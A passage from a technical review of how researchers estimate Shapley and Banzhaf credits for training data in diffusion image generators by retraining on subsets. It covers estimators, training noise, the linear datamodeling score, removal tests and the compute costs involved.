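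Li and Yu (2024), in *One Sample Fits All*, avoid this by sorting the trained models by subset size. For each player and each size s, they calculate the mean utility of the subsets of size s that contain the player, and subtract the mean utility of the subsets of size s − 1 that don't. For A in the three-image game, the exact differences are

- size 1: 6 − 0 = 6
- size 2: 7.5 − 3.5 = 4
- size 3: 9 − 9 = 0

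The Shapley value weights these differences equally, which gives 3.33. The Banzhaf value weights them by 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which gives 3.5. Any other semivalue uses different weights, all between 0 and 1, and requires no further training. Every player's estimate still uses every trained model, because each model goes into one average for the players in its training subset and another for the players outside it.

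Li and Yu draw subsets of size s from n players with probability proportional to 1/√(s(n − s)). For a fixed ℓ₂ error and utilities within a fixed range, they prove that the number of models needed for the Shapley value grows as n log n, compared with n(log n)² in the best previous guarantee. The new rate matches that of sample reuse with the Banzhaf value, so in theory the number of models needed no longer grows faster for the Shapley value. With the same sampling distribution, the number needed for the Banzhaf value grows as n^(3/2) log n. A version that adjusts the distribution of sizes to the chosen semivalue achieves n log n for both.

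In a test with 24 training images of clothing and a small classifier, the measured errors fell roughly as the theory predicts. However, before sampling begins, the method has to measure the utility of every subset with zero, one, n − 1 or n players. This requires 2n + 2 models, or 518 image generators for 258 artists.

### Regression for the Banzhaf value

Sample reuse is noisy because it ignores which other players are in each subset. *Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) uses a regression to account for the other players. It codes each player as +½ if the player is in a subset and −½ if not, then finds the coefficients that best predict the utilities. If the regression includes all 2ⁿ subsets, the coefficients are exactly the Banzhaf values. Unlike KernelSHAP, it doesn't constrain the sum of the coefficients, because the Banzhaf value doesn't satisfy efficiency.

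Whenever they draw a subset, they also add its complement, which consists of the players the subset leaves out. If the full set is A, B and C, then A is paired with BC. The codes for the two subsets are opposites, so any amount common to all the utilities cancels out.

Suppose a researcher has trained on all six subsets of the three-image game other than the empty and full sets. These make three complementary pairs:

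| Estimator | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum sample reuse | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| Kernel Banzhaf | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Exact Banzhaf value | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

Both estimators use the same six models, but the regression comes much closer.

Liu and colleagues found a similar advantage in tests on eight datasets, with 20 utilities per player. They measured relative squared error, the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared true credits. The median error was at most 0.12% for Kernel Banzhaf on every dataset, compared with 0.2% to 1.7% for simple Monte Carlo and 3.7% to 5.5% for sample reuse.

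Sample reuse did worse than simple Monte Carlo in these tests, the opposite of what Wang and Jia found, probably because the players had nearly additive effects. If a player adds the same amount to every subset, simple Monte Carlo finds that amount exactly from a single pair of models. Sample reuse still has to average out the effects of the other players, whose presence varies randomly between subsets. For a purely additive utility with n players and m sampled subsets, its expected relative squared error is about (n − 1)/m, or roughly 5% at 20 subsets per player, which is close to what Liu and colleagues measured. Simple Monte Carlo loses much of this advantage when a player's marginal contributions vary a lot from subset to subset, as they do for duplicates.

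The theoretical guarantee for Kernel Banzhaf also depends on how close the utility is to additive. With O(n log(n/δ) + n/(δε)) models, the squared ℓ₂ error is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

εγ × (the sum of the squared Banzhaf values)

Here γ is the regression's squared misfit divided by the squared size of its predictions, both taken over all subsets. Liu and colleagues describe γ as typically small, but the median in their experiments was around 100, which would make the guarantee a hundred times weaker than it looks. γ is large partly because the regression has no constant term, so the average utility counts as misfit. In the three-image game, γ is 4.7, and subtracting the average utility first would reduce it to 0.42. Pairing already cancels that average in practice, so the estimates can be much better than the guarantee suggests.

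### Correcting a prediction

Regression estimates are biased, unlike those from permutation sampling. If a researcher repeated the procedure many times with samples of the same size, the average of the regression estimates could differ from the true value. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) removes the bias by using the regression as a first guess and then estimating its error.

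They fit a simple function f that predicts a subset's utility from its members. Its Shapley or Banzhaf values are easy to calculate exactly. By linearity, a player's credit under the true utility is

φᵢ(v) = φᵢ(f) + φᵢ(v − f)

The first term is exact. The second is the credit for v − f, the part of v that f fails to predict, and is estimated from the sampled subsets by a weighted form of sample reuse. If f predicts well, v − f is small everywhere, so noise has little effect on the estimate.

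Their version multiplies each utility by a fixed weight, whereas Wang and Jia's separately averages the utilities of subsets with and without a player. The size of the utilities therefore also affects the noise in their version, which makes the correction matter more than in Wang and Jia's. Without a first guess, the fixed-weight version would give B a Banzhaf credit of −5 from the four subsets A, AC, B and C, because B appears in only one of them, while Wang and Jia's gives 0.67.

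The function f also has to be tested on subsets it wasn't fitted to, or its errors will look too small. Witter and colleagues split the sample into ten parts, fit f to nine of them, estimate the correction from the tenth, and repeat until each part has been held out once. For Banzhaf values estimated from independent coin-toss subsets, they guarantee that with k parts and k²n/(εδ) models, the squared ℓ₂ error is at most 4ε times the average squared error of the worst of the k fitted functions, with probability 1 − δ.

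In their Shapley tests on eight datasets, with 40 utilities per player, using decision trees for f gave an average error 11 times lower than permutation sampling and 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP. A linear f removed the bias, but its average error was 17% higher than that of Leverage SHAP, an improved form of KernelSHAP. The tree version does worse than KernelSHAP when the sample is small. For 258 artists, 40 utilities per player would mean training 10,320 generators.

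Both Liu and colleagues and Witter and colleagues ran their experiments on feature attribution, where the players are the inputs to a trained model. Measuring a utility there means rerunning the model with some inputs replaced, which is quick and usually gives the same answer every time. Their results are good evidence about how the estimators handle a limited sample. How large the gains would be for image generators depends on how well a simple function can predict the generators' utilities, which these experiments don't test.

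A researcher could also skip the correction and calculate the credits directly from the fitted function, but any error in the function then carries over into the credits. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) fit a compact function that can represent duplicates and other joint effects, then calculate both Shapley and Banzhaf values from it without training any more models. On a reasoning task with 24 groups of training data, one version, fitted to about 0.006% of all the subsets, predicted results for unseen subsets with 89% less error than a linear function.

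### Sampling error and training randomness

The errors so far come from leaving subsets out. Training randomness adds a separate error to each utility. Suppose an unlucky training run gives AC a utility of 7 instead of 9. In the permutation example, A's estimate falls from 4 to 3 and B's rises from 3 to 4, so B now ranks above A. In the sample-reuse example, each utility is used in every player's estimate, so the same run changes all three credits, to 3 for A, 1.33 for B and −2 for C.

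Sampling more subsets reduces the sampling error, which disappears once the sample includes every subset. Using every subset is feasible with four painters, and any remaining error then comes from the utilities. Averaging repeated runs reduces that error, and five independent runs cut the random variation by a little more than half. Wang and Jia averaged 50 evaluations per subset in one experiment to approximate noise-free utilities.

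With many players, training on new subsets is often a better use of computation than repeating every run. If the training errors are independent, they partly cancel across different subsets, just as they do across repeated runs on the same subset. New subsets also reduce the sampling error, so sample reuse then gives more accurate estimates with new subsets than with repeats for the same number of training runs. A few repeats are still needed to estimate the training randomness.

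Wang and Jia's own guarantee is weaker because it allows for errors of any kind, including ones that consistently favour certain players. If the measured utilities have a root-mean-square error of η, the bound on the largest credit error rises by 2η, and sampling more subsets doesn't reduce this increase.

When Liu and colleagues added random noise to every utility, simple Monte Carlo became the least accurate method at every noise level, probably because each marginal contribution is the difference between two noisy scores. Kernel Banzhaf was the most accurate at low noise levels, but its advantage over sample reuse disappeared as the noise increased. An image generator's utility is noisy even after training ends if it is computed from a limited batch of generated images, so the results without noise probably overstate how much Kernel Banzhaf's regression would help.

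Sampling more subsets doesn't correct an error in the utility of the full training set. KernelSHAP forces the credits to add up to v(N) − v(∅), and the changes in each random order add up to the same amount. If the only model trained on the full set scores 2 points too high by chance, the credits will add up to 2 points too many. Training the full model a few more times and averaging the scores reduces this error for all the players.

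## Why is retraining on subsets the reference standard?

The Shapley and Banzhaf values are both computed from v(S), the score of a model trained on a subset S of the training data, so training a model on S and scoring it gives v(S) directly. Any method that uses less compute has to predict that score without the training run, and the prediction is wrong if retraining gives a different score.

According to *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library for data attribution, computing every data point's Shapley value would in principle solve the attribution problem exactly. Training randomness would still cause some error, but averaging repeated runs reduces it. A shortcut can be wrong in the same direction every time, and averaging doesn't reduce that error.

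Retraining is the right reference only for the training procedure that defines v(S), and Lu and colleagues used three procedures. They trained a small diffusion model from scratch on CIFAR-20, a set of 10,000 tiny photographs in which each of 20 classes is a player. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion (continued training the finished model on new data) on ArtBench, a set of paintings by 258 artists. They fine-tuned FLUX on Fashion-Product, a set of product photographs from 100 brands, using LoRA, which trains a small set of extra parameters and leaves the model's own unchanged. Fine-tuning measures only what the players add to the base model, which may already have learned from some of the same paintings.

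The result also depends on what the researcher measures after training. In *Diffusion Attribution Score*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024) define a training image's influence by removing it, retraining and comparing the two models, but they argue that diffusion loss is a poor basis for the comparison. Suppose the true noise in one pixel is 0, the full model estimates it as +1 and the retrained model estimates it as −1. Both have a squared error of 1, so the loss is the same even though the estimates differ by 2. They instead use the squared difference between the two estimates, which is 4 here. Retraining gives the correct value of either measure, but researchers still have to choose which one to use.

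### What to hold fixed

The retrained models should differ only in their data, but changing the amount of data forces a choice about how long to train. Lu and colleagues trained their full CIFAR-20 model for 30,000 steps on 256 images at a time, or 768 passes through the data. With the same number of steps on half the data, the model would see each remaining image 1,536 times, making it more likely to copy its training images. With the same number of passes (epochs), it would train for only 15,000 steps and might do worse for that reason alone. Each player would then get some credit for lengthening training.

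Very small subsets make the problem worse. The ArtBench schedule was 200 epochs with 64 images per step, and the learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter update, rose gradually over the first 500 steps. An average artist has about 19 paintings, so a model trained on one artist would take one step per epoch and stop after 200 steps, before the learning rate reached its full value. Fixing the number of steps is better for finding out what the same amount of computation would have produced with less data, while fixing the number of epochs suits a developer who would have shortened training to match the smaller dataset.

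Starting every run from the same random parameters reduces noise less than one might expect. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) examines three sources of randomness in image classifiers: the initial parameters, the order of the data, and random alterations to the training images. In runs of 32 epochs or more, varying any one of them produced about as much variation in accuracy as varying all three. Removing a player changes the order of the data, so identical starting parameters don't isolate the player's effect.

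Using the same random seeds for every subset can still remove part of the noise. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) points out that a seed raising every subset's score by the same amount does not change how the subsets compare. Seed effects that differ between subsets remain.

When prompts name the contributors, researchers also have to choose which prompts to use for each subset. Each ArtBench caption reads "a Post-Impressionist painting by" followed by the artist's name. Lu and colleagues define a subset's utility using only its members' prompts, so adding an artist changes the prompts as well as the training data. An artist whose prompt produces attractive pictures can therefore raise the average aesthetic score without changing how the model responds to any other prompt. Using the same prompts for every subset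 would avoid this, but some prompts would then name artists whose paintings the model hadn't trained on.

To measure the effect on a single picture, a researcher also fixes the generation seed. How much the picture changes then depends heavily on the size of the training set. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) trained pairs of models on separate sets of face photographs. When the sets were small, the two models turned the same noise into different pictures, each resembling its own model's training data. By 10,000 to 100,000 photographs, the outputs had converged. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) shows similar agreement between models trained on separate sets of 30,000 faces, even when their architectures differed. If replacing every training image barely changes the picture, removing a few may change it less than chance variation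 between training runs could.

### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers often use retraining to check credits they obtained some other way. The most common check is the subset-ranking test on which leave-one-out did poorly, known as the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The researcher retrains on M held-out subsets, each containing the same fraction α of the players. If τᵢ is the credit that the method under test gives player i, then

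LDS = ρ( {Σ_{i ∈ Sⱼ} τᵢ}, {v(Sⱼ)} ), for j = 1 to M

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. A perfect match in order scores 100% and an exact reversal −100%. When the utility concerns a single generated image, researchers calculate the score for each image separately and average the results. Lu and colleagues used α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, with 100 subsets for each.

Suppose a method gives Monet a credit of 5, Van Gogh 3, Picasso 2 and Rembrandt 1. With α at one half, each subset contains two painters:

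| Subset | Summed credit (rank) | Utility after retraining (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Monet, Van Gogh | 8 (1st) | 12 (1st) |
| Monet, Rembrandt | 6 (2nd) | 9 (3rd) |
| Van Gogh, Picasso | 5 (3rd) | 10 (2nd) |
| Picasso, Rembrandt | 3 (4th) | 4 (4th) |

When there are no ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/[M(M² − 1)], where d is the difference between a subset's two ranks. Two subsets have ranks that differ by one, so the LDS is 1 − 12/60, or 80%.

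The LDS depends only on the order of the subsets' totals, so it can't show whether the amounts are right. Multiplying every credit by 1,000 would leave it at 80%. Subtracting 10 from every credit would also leave it unchanged, because each subset has two painters and every total would fall by 20. All four painters would then have negative credit. Errors like these would be a serious problem for a payment scheme.

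The LDS also treats credits as if they simply add up, and exact Shapley values can fail on that count. In the earlier three-image game, A and B are near-identical lighthouse photographs and C is a stormy sea. The Shapley values are 3.33, 3.33 and 2.33, and the leave-one-out credits are 0, 0 and 3. Testing both sets of credits on every subset of a given size gives:

| α | Subsets | Utilities | LDS of exact Shapley values | LDS of leave-one-out |
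|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | A, B, C | 6, 6, 1 | 100% | −100% |
| 2/3 | AB, AC, BC | 6, 9, 9 | −100% | 100% |

Among the pairs, AB has the lowest utility because the second lighthouse adds nothing, but it has the highest total Shapley credit. Such a complete reversal is unlikely with many players and few duplicates. Still, a low LDS doesn't prove that a method's credits are far from the Shapley values, and the choice of α can favour one method over another. That choice also affects the comparison between Shapley and Banzhaf, since subsets with half the players resemble the coin-toss subsets behind the Banzhaf value. Comparing an estimate with exact values checks it directly, but exact values require retraining on every subset, which is practical only for very few players.

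With a single global utility and 100 subsets, a method with no predictive ability has about a one in twenty probability of scoring above 20% or below −20% by chance. Vary and colleagues show that the usual formula is biased when there are few subsets. If the summed credits and utilities follow bell curves, this bias is at most about half a percentage point with 100 subsets but can exceed ten points with four.

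Training randomness can have a much larger effect. If λ is the variance in utility due to training randomness divided by the variance due to the choice of subset, and the researcher averages R runs per subset, then

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

This formula is for ordinary correlation, but rank correlation shrinks in much the same way. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, Vary and colleagues estimated a median λ of 3.43 for single test images. At that noise level, even perfect predictions would correlate at only 0.48 with the results of one run per subset, 0.68 with the average of three runs and 0.77 with the average of five. An LDS of 30% could therefore come from a mediocre method tested on reliable utilities or from a good one tested on noisy utilities. Comparing methods on the same retrained models is safer, because the noise lowers all their scores by the same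 factor. Vary and colleagues also correct for the noise, which they estimate from at least two runs per subset.

### Removal tests

In a removal test, the researcher removes the players with the highest credit, retrains, and measures how much the utility changes. Lu and colleagues ran one after fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on images of skin lesions from ten hospitals. In the generated images, signs of a patient's sex and signs of melanoma had a correlation of 0.21, which ideally would have been near zero. They used this correlation as the utility and estimated each hospital's Shapley value. When they removed the hospital with the highest credit and retrained, the correlation almost disappeared. Removing the hospital whose own labels had the strongest link between sex and melanoma only reduced it to 0.11.

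This is persuasive evidence that they found the main source of the problem, and it is useful even to someone with no interest in Shapley values. But it tests only the top of the ranking, because the result would be the same if the credits of the other nine hospitals were in the wrong order.

A removal test can also count against correct credits. In the three-image game, A and B share the highest Shapley value, but removing one of them leaves the utility at 9. Leave-one-out ranks C first, and removing C lowers the utility to 6, so leave-one-out appears to be the better method. If the researcher removes two images, the Shapley ranking takes out A and B, and the utility drops to 1. Leave-one-out takes out C and either A or B, which leaves the utility at 6. Which method appears better depends on how many images the researcher removes, so it makes sense to test several cut-offs. Mlodozeniec, Immer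 and colleagues (2024) removed 2% and 10% of the training images in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*.

Researchers can also run the test by removing the lowest-ranked players, expecting little harm or even an improvement. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing groups of training images mostly increased the diffusion loss on generated images, including in many cases where their method had predicted a decrease. A small loss of quality after removing the lowest-ranked players therefore doesn't prove that the ranking is wrong.

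Small differences between cut-offs may be noise. When Lu and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of fashion brands, the diversity of the generated images rose by 9.4%, 5.2%, 12.8% and 7.5%. The standard deviations across five seeds were between 3 and 5 percentage points. This is fairly good evidence that removing these brands did no harm, but it doesn't show that 15% is a better cut-off than 10%.

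### How well does retraining repeat itself?

Lu and colleagues measured this directly by training on the same 100 subsets again with new random seeds. They divided the typical (root-mean-square) difference in utility between runs by the range of the utilities:

| Dataset | Training | Difference in utility between runs | Similarity of pictures from the same noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-20 | from scratch | 0.053 | 0.802 |
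| ArtBench | full fine-tuning | 0.082 | 0.601 |
| Fashion-Product | LoRA | 0.116 | 0.871 |

The global utilities repeat fairly well, with typical differences of about 5% to 12% of the range. On CIFAR-20 the mean absolute difference was only 0.023, less than half the root-mean-square difference, which suggests that most subsets repeated closely and a few differed a lot. However, these 100 subsets varied widely in size, which tends to widen the range of utilities. The subsets in an LDS test all contain the same fraction of the players, so their utilities are probably closer together, and the same training noise would change their order more.

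Global utilities such as FID can vary very little between training runs that share much of their training. *NoiseRater* (2026) repeated the last 80,000 steps of training from a checkpoint saved at 400,000 steps. FID was around 60, and its standard deviation between runs was only 0.02 to 0.13. Training each run from scratch would probably have produced more variation, because these runs shared the first five-sixths of their training.

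The last column of the table gives the structural similarity between individual pictures that two models made from the same noise and prompt, where 1 means identical. On ArtBench it averaged 0.601 even though both models had trained on the same paintings. If removing an artist and retraining gave a picture with a similarity of 0.6 to the original, that alone would not be evidence that the artist had influenced the original. A removal test on a single picture therefore needs a second control, retraining on the full data with a new seed, in addition to removing random images.

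How closely individual pictures match is a poor predictor of how repeatable a global utility is. Fashion-Product had the most similar pictures but the least repeatable utilities. Its pictures may have matched so well partly because product photographs often have plain backgrounds.

Single-image utilities are likely to be noisier than global ones for two reasons. First, a global utility combines many pictures, so random changes that affect each one separately partly cancel. Averaging 100 pictures would reduce independent errors tenfold, but the actual reduction is smaller because one training run affects every picture. Second, the choice of subset may make little difference to any one picture. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that with enough training data, the log-likelihood of a generated picture was nearly the same whichever half of the data they removed. That alone doesn't make the utility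 unreliable, since the variation from training randomness could be just as small. Reliability depends on λ, the ratio between these two sources of variation.

Vary and colleagues measured this ratio for individual test examples, though not for image generators. They found 3.43 for CIFAR-10 classifiers, 0.19 for the language model BERT and 0.39 for GPT-2. The classifiers were trained from scratch, while both language models were fine-tuned from pretrained parameters, which may explain much of the difference. If so, single-image utilities could be far more reliable for a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion than for a small generator trained from scratch, but the low picture similarity on ArtBench is a reason for caution.

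Mlodozeniec and colleagues also scored retraining as a method, using one retrained model to predict the average of several others trained on the same data. At the noise level of the CIFAR-10 classifiers, a single run would correlate at only about 0.37 with the average of five others. One training run per subset can therefore be a poor reference for a single image, even though it measures the right quantity.

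Another way to deal with training noise is to eliminate it. Quirke and colleagues provide a deterministic training program, which produces the same model every time from the same data and settings. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and checked their credits against 400 retrained models. Their most exact method reached an LDS of 98%, so near-perfect prediction is possible in at least one short fine-tuning task. But credits for one fixed set of random choices describe what that particular run would have produced, and a different seed might give different credits.

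### Known exemplars as an alternative

In *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023) considered retraining large generators on many subsets infeasible and created a test in which they already knew one source of influence. They fine-tuned a pretrained Stable Diffusion model on an exemplar, either one photograph of an object or a small group of pictures in one style, and then generated pictures using a special word tied to the exemplar. The exemplar must have influenced these pictures, because the fine-tuning taught the model what the word meant.

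An attribution method passes if it ranks the exemplar above other training images. Wang, Efros and colleagues mixed the exemplars with a million random images from LAION, the collection used to train Stable Diffusion, and measured how often each method ranked the correct exemplars in its top ten. Ranking images by similarity, using existing image-recognition networks, placed 19% to 55% of the object exemplars and 17% to 23% of the style exemplars in the top ten. Random guessing would place about 0.001% there. Fine-tuning took six minutes per model, so they could build the test from more than 18,000 models and 4 million generated images.

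The test shows that the exemplar had some influence, but not how much. Wang, Efros and colleagues acknowledge that the pretraining images also influence the generated images, but the test counts every pretraining image as a wrong answer. A LAION image of an acorn squash might have contributed a great deal to a generated squash, but a method that ranked it above the exemplar would score lower.

The model trains on exemplars last, in a separate stage, so each exemplar has far more effect than one image among millions in ordinary training. Its influence is also easy to see, because Wang, Efros and colleagues left out object categories for which the fine-tuned model failed to reproduce the exemplar faithfully. This selection favours methods that look for visual similarity. Results on exemplars don't show whether those methods would find a training image that improved the lighting in a picture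 without resembling it.

Wang, Efros and colleagues checked whether networks that did well on their test also did well with larger fine-tuning sets of unrelated images. Across the networks they compared, the correlation between the two results was 0.85 for sets of one image, 0.89 for 10 and 0.79 for 100, but only 0.10 for 1,000. A method that does well with exemplars may therefore do poorly when many images share the influence, which is the situation Shapley and Banzhaf values are meant to handle.

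## What does the retraining cost?

The time needed to estimate Shapley or Banzhaf values by retraining is

total time = M × R × (T + K × g)

Here M is the number of subsets, R is the number of training runs per subset and T is the time to train one model. To measure a utility such as FID, the researcher also generates K images from each model, at g seconds per image.

Lu and colleagues report the average time per subset, including generation. Retraining their small CIFAR-20 model from scratch took 234.36 minutes, fully fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on ArtBench took 128.83, and fine-tuning FLUX with LoRA on Fashion-Product took 105.24. FLUX is by far the largest of these models, but it took the least time because they ran it on H200 graphics processors (GPUs), which are much faster than the A40s they used for the other two.

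They estimated Shapley values from 600 to 800 subsets, with a faster substitute for retraining, and then retrained on 100 held-out subsets at each of three sizes to test the results. The hours in this table are calculations of what retraining would take on one machine, with one run per subset:

| | CIFAR-20 | ArtBench | Fashion-Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 20 classes | 258 artists | 100 brands |
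| Subsets for the estimate | 600 | 700 | 800 |
| Hours to retrain on them | 2,344 | 1,503 | 1,403 |
| Hours for 300 test subsets | 1,172 | 644 | 526 |

The CIFAR-20 estimate would take 98 days and the test another 49. Exact values for the 20 classes would require training on all 2²⁰ subsets, which would take about 467 years. Training five models per subset, as Georgiev and colleagues did in their tests, would increase the 98 days to 16 months. The runs are independent, so 100 machines could finish the 600 subsets in a day, but the total machine time would be the same.

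Lin and colleagues did estimate Shapley values by retraining, which took 4.3 days on eight RTX 6000 GPUs for CIFAR-20, 10.4 days for the celebrity faces and 17.1 days for ArtBench. Their CIFAR-20 runs averaged 98 minutes, less than half the time Lu and colleagues needed, although Lin's network had more than three times as many parameters. Lin's runs were probably faster mainly because each trained on 1.3 million images, counting repeats, while each of Lu's trained on 7.7 million. Shorter training saves money, but it also changes the model whose training data is being credited.

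Training on each subset for a fixed number of epochs instead of a fixed number of steps also saves time. The usual sampling schemes for both values include each player half the time on average, so training on a subset takes about half as long as training the full model.

### What more subsets buy

Lin and colleagues also used the LDS to test how well their retrained Shapley values predicted the utilities of held-out subsets containing half the players. For CIFAR-20, going from 100 to 500 subsets raised the computation from about 160 to 820 GPU-hours and the LDS from 49% to 71%. For the celebrity faces, the same increase raised the computation from 400 to 2,000 GPU-hours and the LDS from 19% to only 29%, after a peak of 35% at 300 subsets. On ArtBench, the LDS was 52% with 1,000 subsets, which took about 3,300 GPU-hours.

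These estimates come from actual retraining, so errors in a faster substitute can't explain the low scores. The celebrity experiment used 10 subsets per player, compared with 25 for CIFAR-20, so sampling error may explain part of the gap. Noise in the test utilities and joint effects between players also lower the LDS, and using more subsets for the estimate wouldn't reduce either.

### Why single images are rarely the players

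At the ArtBench rate, permutation sampling would take 23 days to go through one random order of the 258 artists, which would give each artist a single marginal contribution. If each of the 5,000 paintings were a player, one order would take 447 days. CIFAR-20 comes from CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training photographs. One order of those would take 22 years at the CIFAR-20 rate.

Even when every model is reused, a good estimate can still take many models. KernelSHAP needs about as many models as players, because with fewer models many different sets of credits fit the utilities equally well. Sample reuse gives a Banzhaf estimate from any number of models, but the estimate may be useless. With 50,000 players, 600 models and a purely additive utility, the sum of squared errors would be about 83 times the sum of squared credits.

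Testing the credits assigned to training images takes far fewer retrained models than estimating them, because the linear datamodeling score (LDS) compares only the totals for whole subsets. Researchers who credit single images therefore often use a method that needs less compute and retrain only to check it. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) does this with 64 half-size subsets for diffusion models and 100 for other models.

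*Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) rejects the LDS partly because training many text-to-image models takes so much computation, and partly because the paper addresses a different question: which training images support a particular feature of a picture, such as its style. Its main test is whether the highest-ranked training images contain that feature. This takes much less computation, but it doesn't test causal contribution.

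### The cost of generating images

A utility based on diffusion loss doesn't require generating images, but FID and Inception Score require thousands. Lu and colleagues generated 10,240 images per CIFAR-20 model, which is manageable because the images are tiny. Generating images took 21 of the 98 minutes that Lin and colleagues spent on each CIFAR-20 subset.

On ArtBench, training took them 191 minutes and generation only 6.4, but they generated just 50 paintings per model. At the same rate, 10,240 paintings would take nearly 22 hours, about seven times as long as the training. Their utility was the 90th percentile of the aesthetic scores, which with 50 paintings depends on roughly the best five or six, so generating fewer paintings saves time but makes the utility noisier.

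If the utility is an average over images, there is a best compromise between generating more images and training more models. For a fixed total time, the noise is lowest when

K = (s/m) × √(T/g)

where s is the standard deviation of scores among images from one model, and m is the standard deviation of the true average score between models. With the ArtBench times, √(T/g) is about 39. If scores vary five times as much within a model as between models, the best choice is about 190 images per model. This formula doesn't work for FID, which is biased when there are few images.

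Faster hardware has reduced the time needed to generate images, but that time is still significant. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier figure of about five GPU-days for 50,000 images. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a text-to-image model takes 1.75 seconds per image on an A100 GPU, or about 24 hours for 50,000. Generating that many images from each of 600 retrained models would still take about 20 months on one GPU.

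### Sharing the retrained models

A researcher who keeps the retrained models can reuse them to attribute any number of generated images. Training the 600 CIFAR-20 models took 2,344 hours, or 14 minutes per image if they are used for 10,000 images. The researcher must still score each image on all 600 models. With 100 random draws of noise per model, scoring one image takes about as much computation as generating 600 images in 100 steps each.

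The same models can also be used to compute several utilities. FID and Inception Score can even use the same generated images, so the second score takes almost no extra compute. Reusing the models doesn't reduce the initial retraining, so it helps a company that expects many requests for credit more than an artist who wants to know about one picture.

LoRA greatly reduces the storage needed to keep the retrained models. The version of FLUX that Lu and colleagues used has 12 billion parameters, but their LoRA runs trained only 358 million added ones. At two bytes per parameter, saving the results for 800 subsets would take about 0.6 terabytes with LoRA and 19 terabytes with full copies.

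If a new contributor joins, the old models still cover the subsets without that contributor, so only subsets that include the newcomer need new training runs. Splitting a contributor into smaller players is harder, because we can't tell which of an artist's paintings mattered from models trained on all of them or none.

The same held-out models for the LDS can test any number of attribution methods, but a removal test needs new models for each method, because each method removes different data. For this reason, Lin and colleagues ran removal tests only on the best method in each category. In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of retrained models by testing 20 generated pictures at once. They found the most influential 2% of training images for each picture, removed all of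 these together, retrained once and regenerated the 20 pictures from the same seeds. Repeating this six times covered 120 pictures with six retrained models per method instead of 120.

The drawback is that each picture is also affected by removing the images chosen for the other 19, up to 40% of the training set in total. Serrà and colleagues correct for much of this by comparing the result with random removal. However, a method that chooses the same images for many pictures removes less data overall, so it may look worse. Serrà and colleagues found little such overlap in their tests.

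### Retraining a generator from scratch

Pretraining, the initial training of a large generator on a broad collection of images, can take much more computation than the runs described so far. *Asuka-FM* (2026) estimates that FLUX.1 dev took more than 100,000 GPU-hours, over 50,000 times as long as one of the LoRA runs by Lu and colleagues.

Costs vary enormously with the size of the model and the training schedule. *Asuka-FM* itself presents a small generator whose main network trained in 149 hours on one consumer GPU. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained a medium-sized generator on up to about 8 million images to study how unsafe training images affect its output. Their 21 runs took about 2,581 hours on H100 GPUs, or 123 hours each. At the larger end, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *i1*, trained a generator that is competitive with leading models, using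 only public data. With the cloud prices listed in *Asuka-FM*, retraining each of these on 600 subsets would cost:

| Generator | Parameters | One run | 600 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Asuka-FM* | 0.21 billion | $49 | $30,000 |
| Friedrich and colleagues | 1.2 billion | $355 | $213,000 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 3 billion | $380,000 | $228 million |

These totals assume that training on each subset takes as long as training on the full dataset, and they leave out image generation. They suggest that a Shapley study of pretraining data is feasible for a modest generator but not for one near the frontier, at least with hundreds of full-length runs.

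Retraining would be more practical with shorter runs and very large players, such as whole datasets. Before training their final model, Zeng and colleagues ran more than 300 controlled experiments, mostly at low resolution, which took over 700,000 hours of computation on Google's TPU chips. They used 12 public datasets and were comparing design choices rather than crediting data. But if each dataset were a player, 300 runs would cover about 7% of the 4,096 possible subsets. That may be enough to usefully estimate what each dataset contributes to a short training run.

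Retraining also requires access to the original training data. Zeng and colleagues point out that many leading generators, including FLUX, have public parameters but undisclosed training data. An outsider can fine-tune such a model on new images, but can't retrain it with a particular artist's work removed.

### What small experiments leave untested

Because retraining takes so much computation, most of the retraining ground truth comes from small models, few players or fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues chose CIFAR-20 to keep the computation feasible, and Lu and colleagues kept only a quarter of each fashion brand's products to reduce the computation for the LDS test. Serrà and colleagues used images 32 or 64 pixels wide, and acknowledge that their datasets are still far from those used to train large commercial generators.

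An individual contributor also makes up a much smaller share of a pretraining collection. Among the 168 million images that Zeng and colleagues used in their experiments, the average ArtBench artist's 19 paintings would be about one image in nine million. Removing them would probably have a tiny effect compared with the variation between training runs.

Small effects are expensive to detect. Suppose a researcher trains R models with an artist's work and R without it, and wants the difference in average utility to be at least two standard errors. If the artist's true effect is δ and the standard deviation between runs is σ, this requires

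R = 8σ²/δ²

Detecting an effect as large as σ takes 8 runs on each side, while detecting one a tenth as large takes 800. Moving from fine-tuning to pretraining can therefore make each run more expensive and also require more runs.

For a large group of images, a few training runs can be enough to measure a leave-one-out effect. When Friedrich and colleagues removed 96,000 unsafe images, 1.2% of their full collection, the share of unsafe pictures the model produced fell from 20.6% to 16.6%. Most of their test prompts were designed to provoke unsafe pictures. Repeating the training with a second seed at three levels of contamination changed the results by at most 0.4 percentage points.

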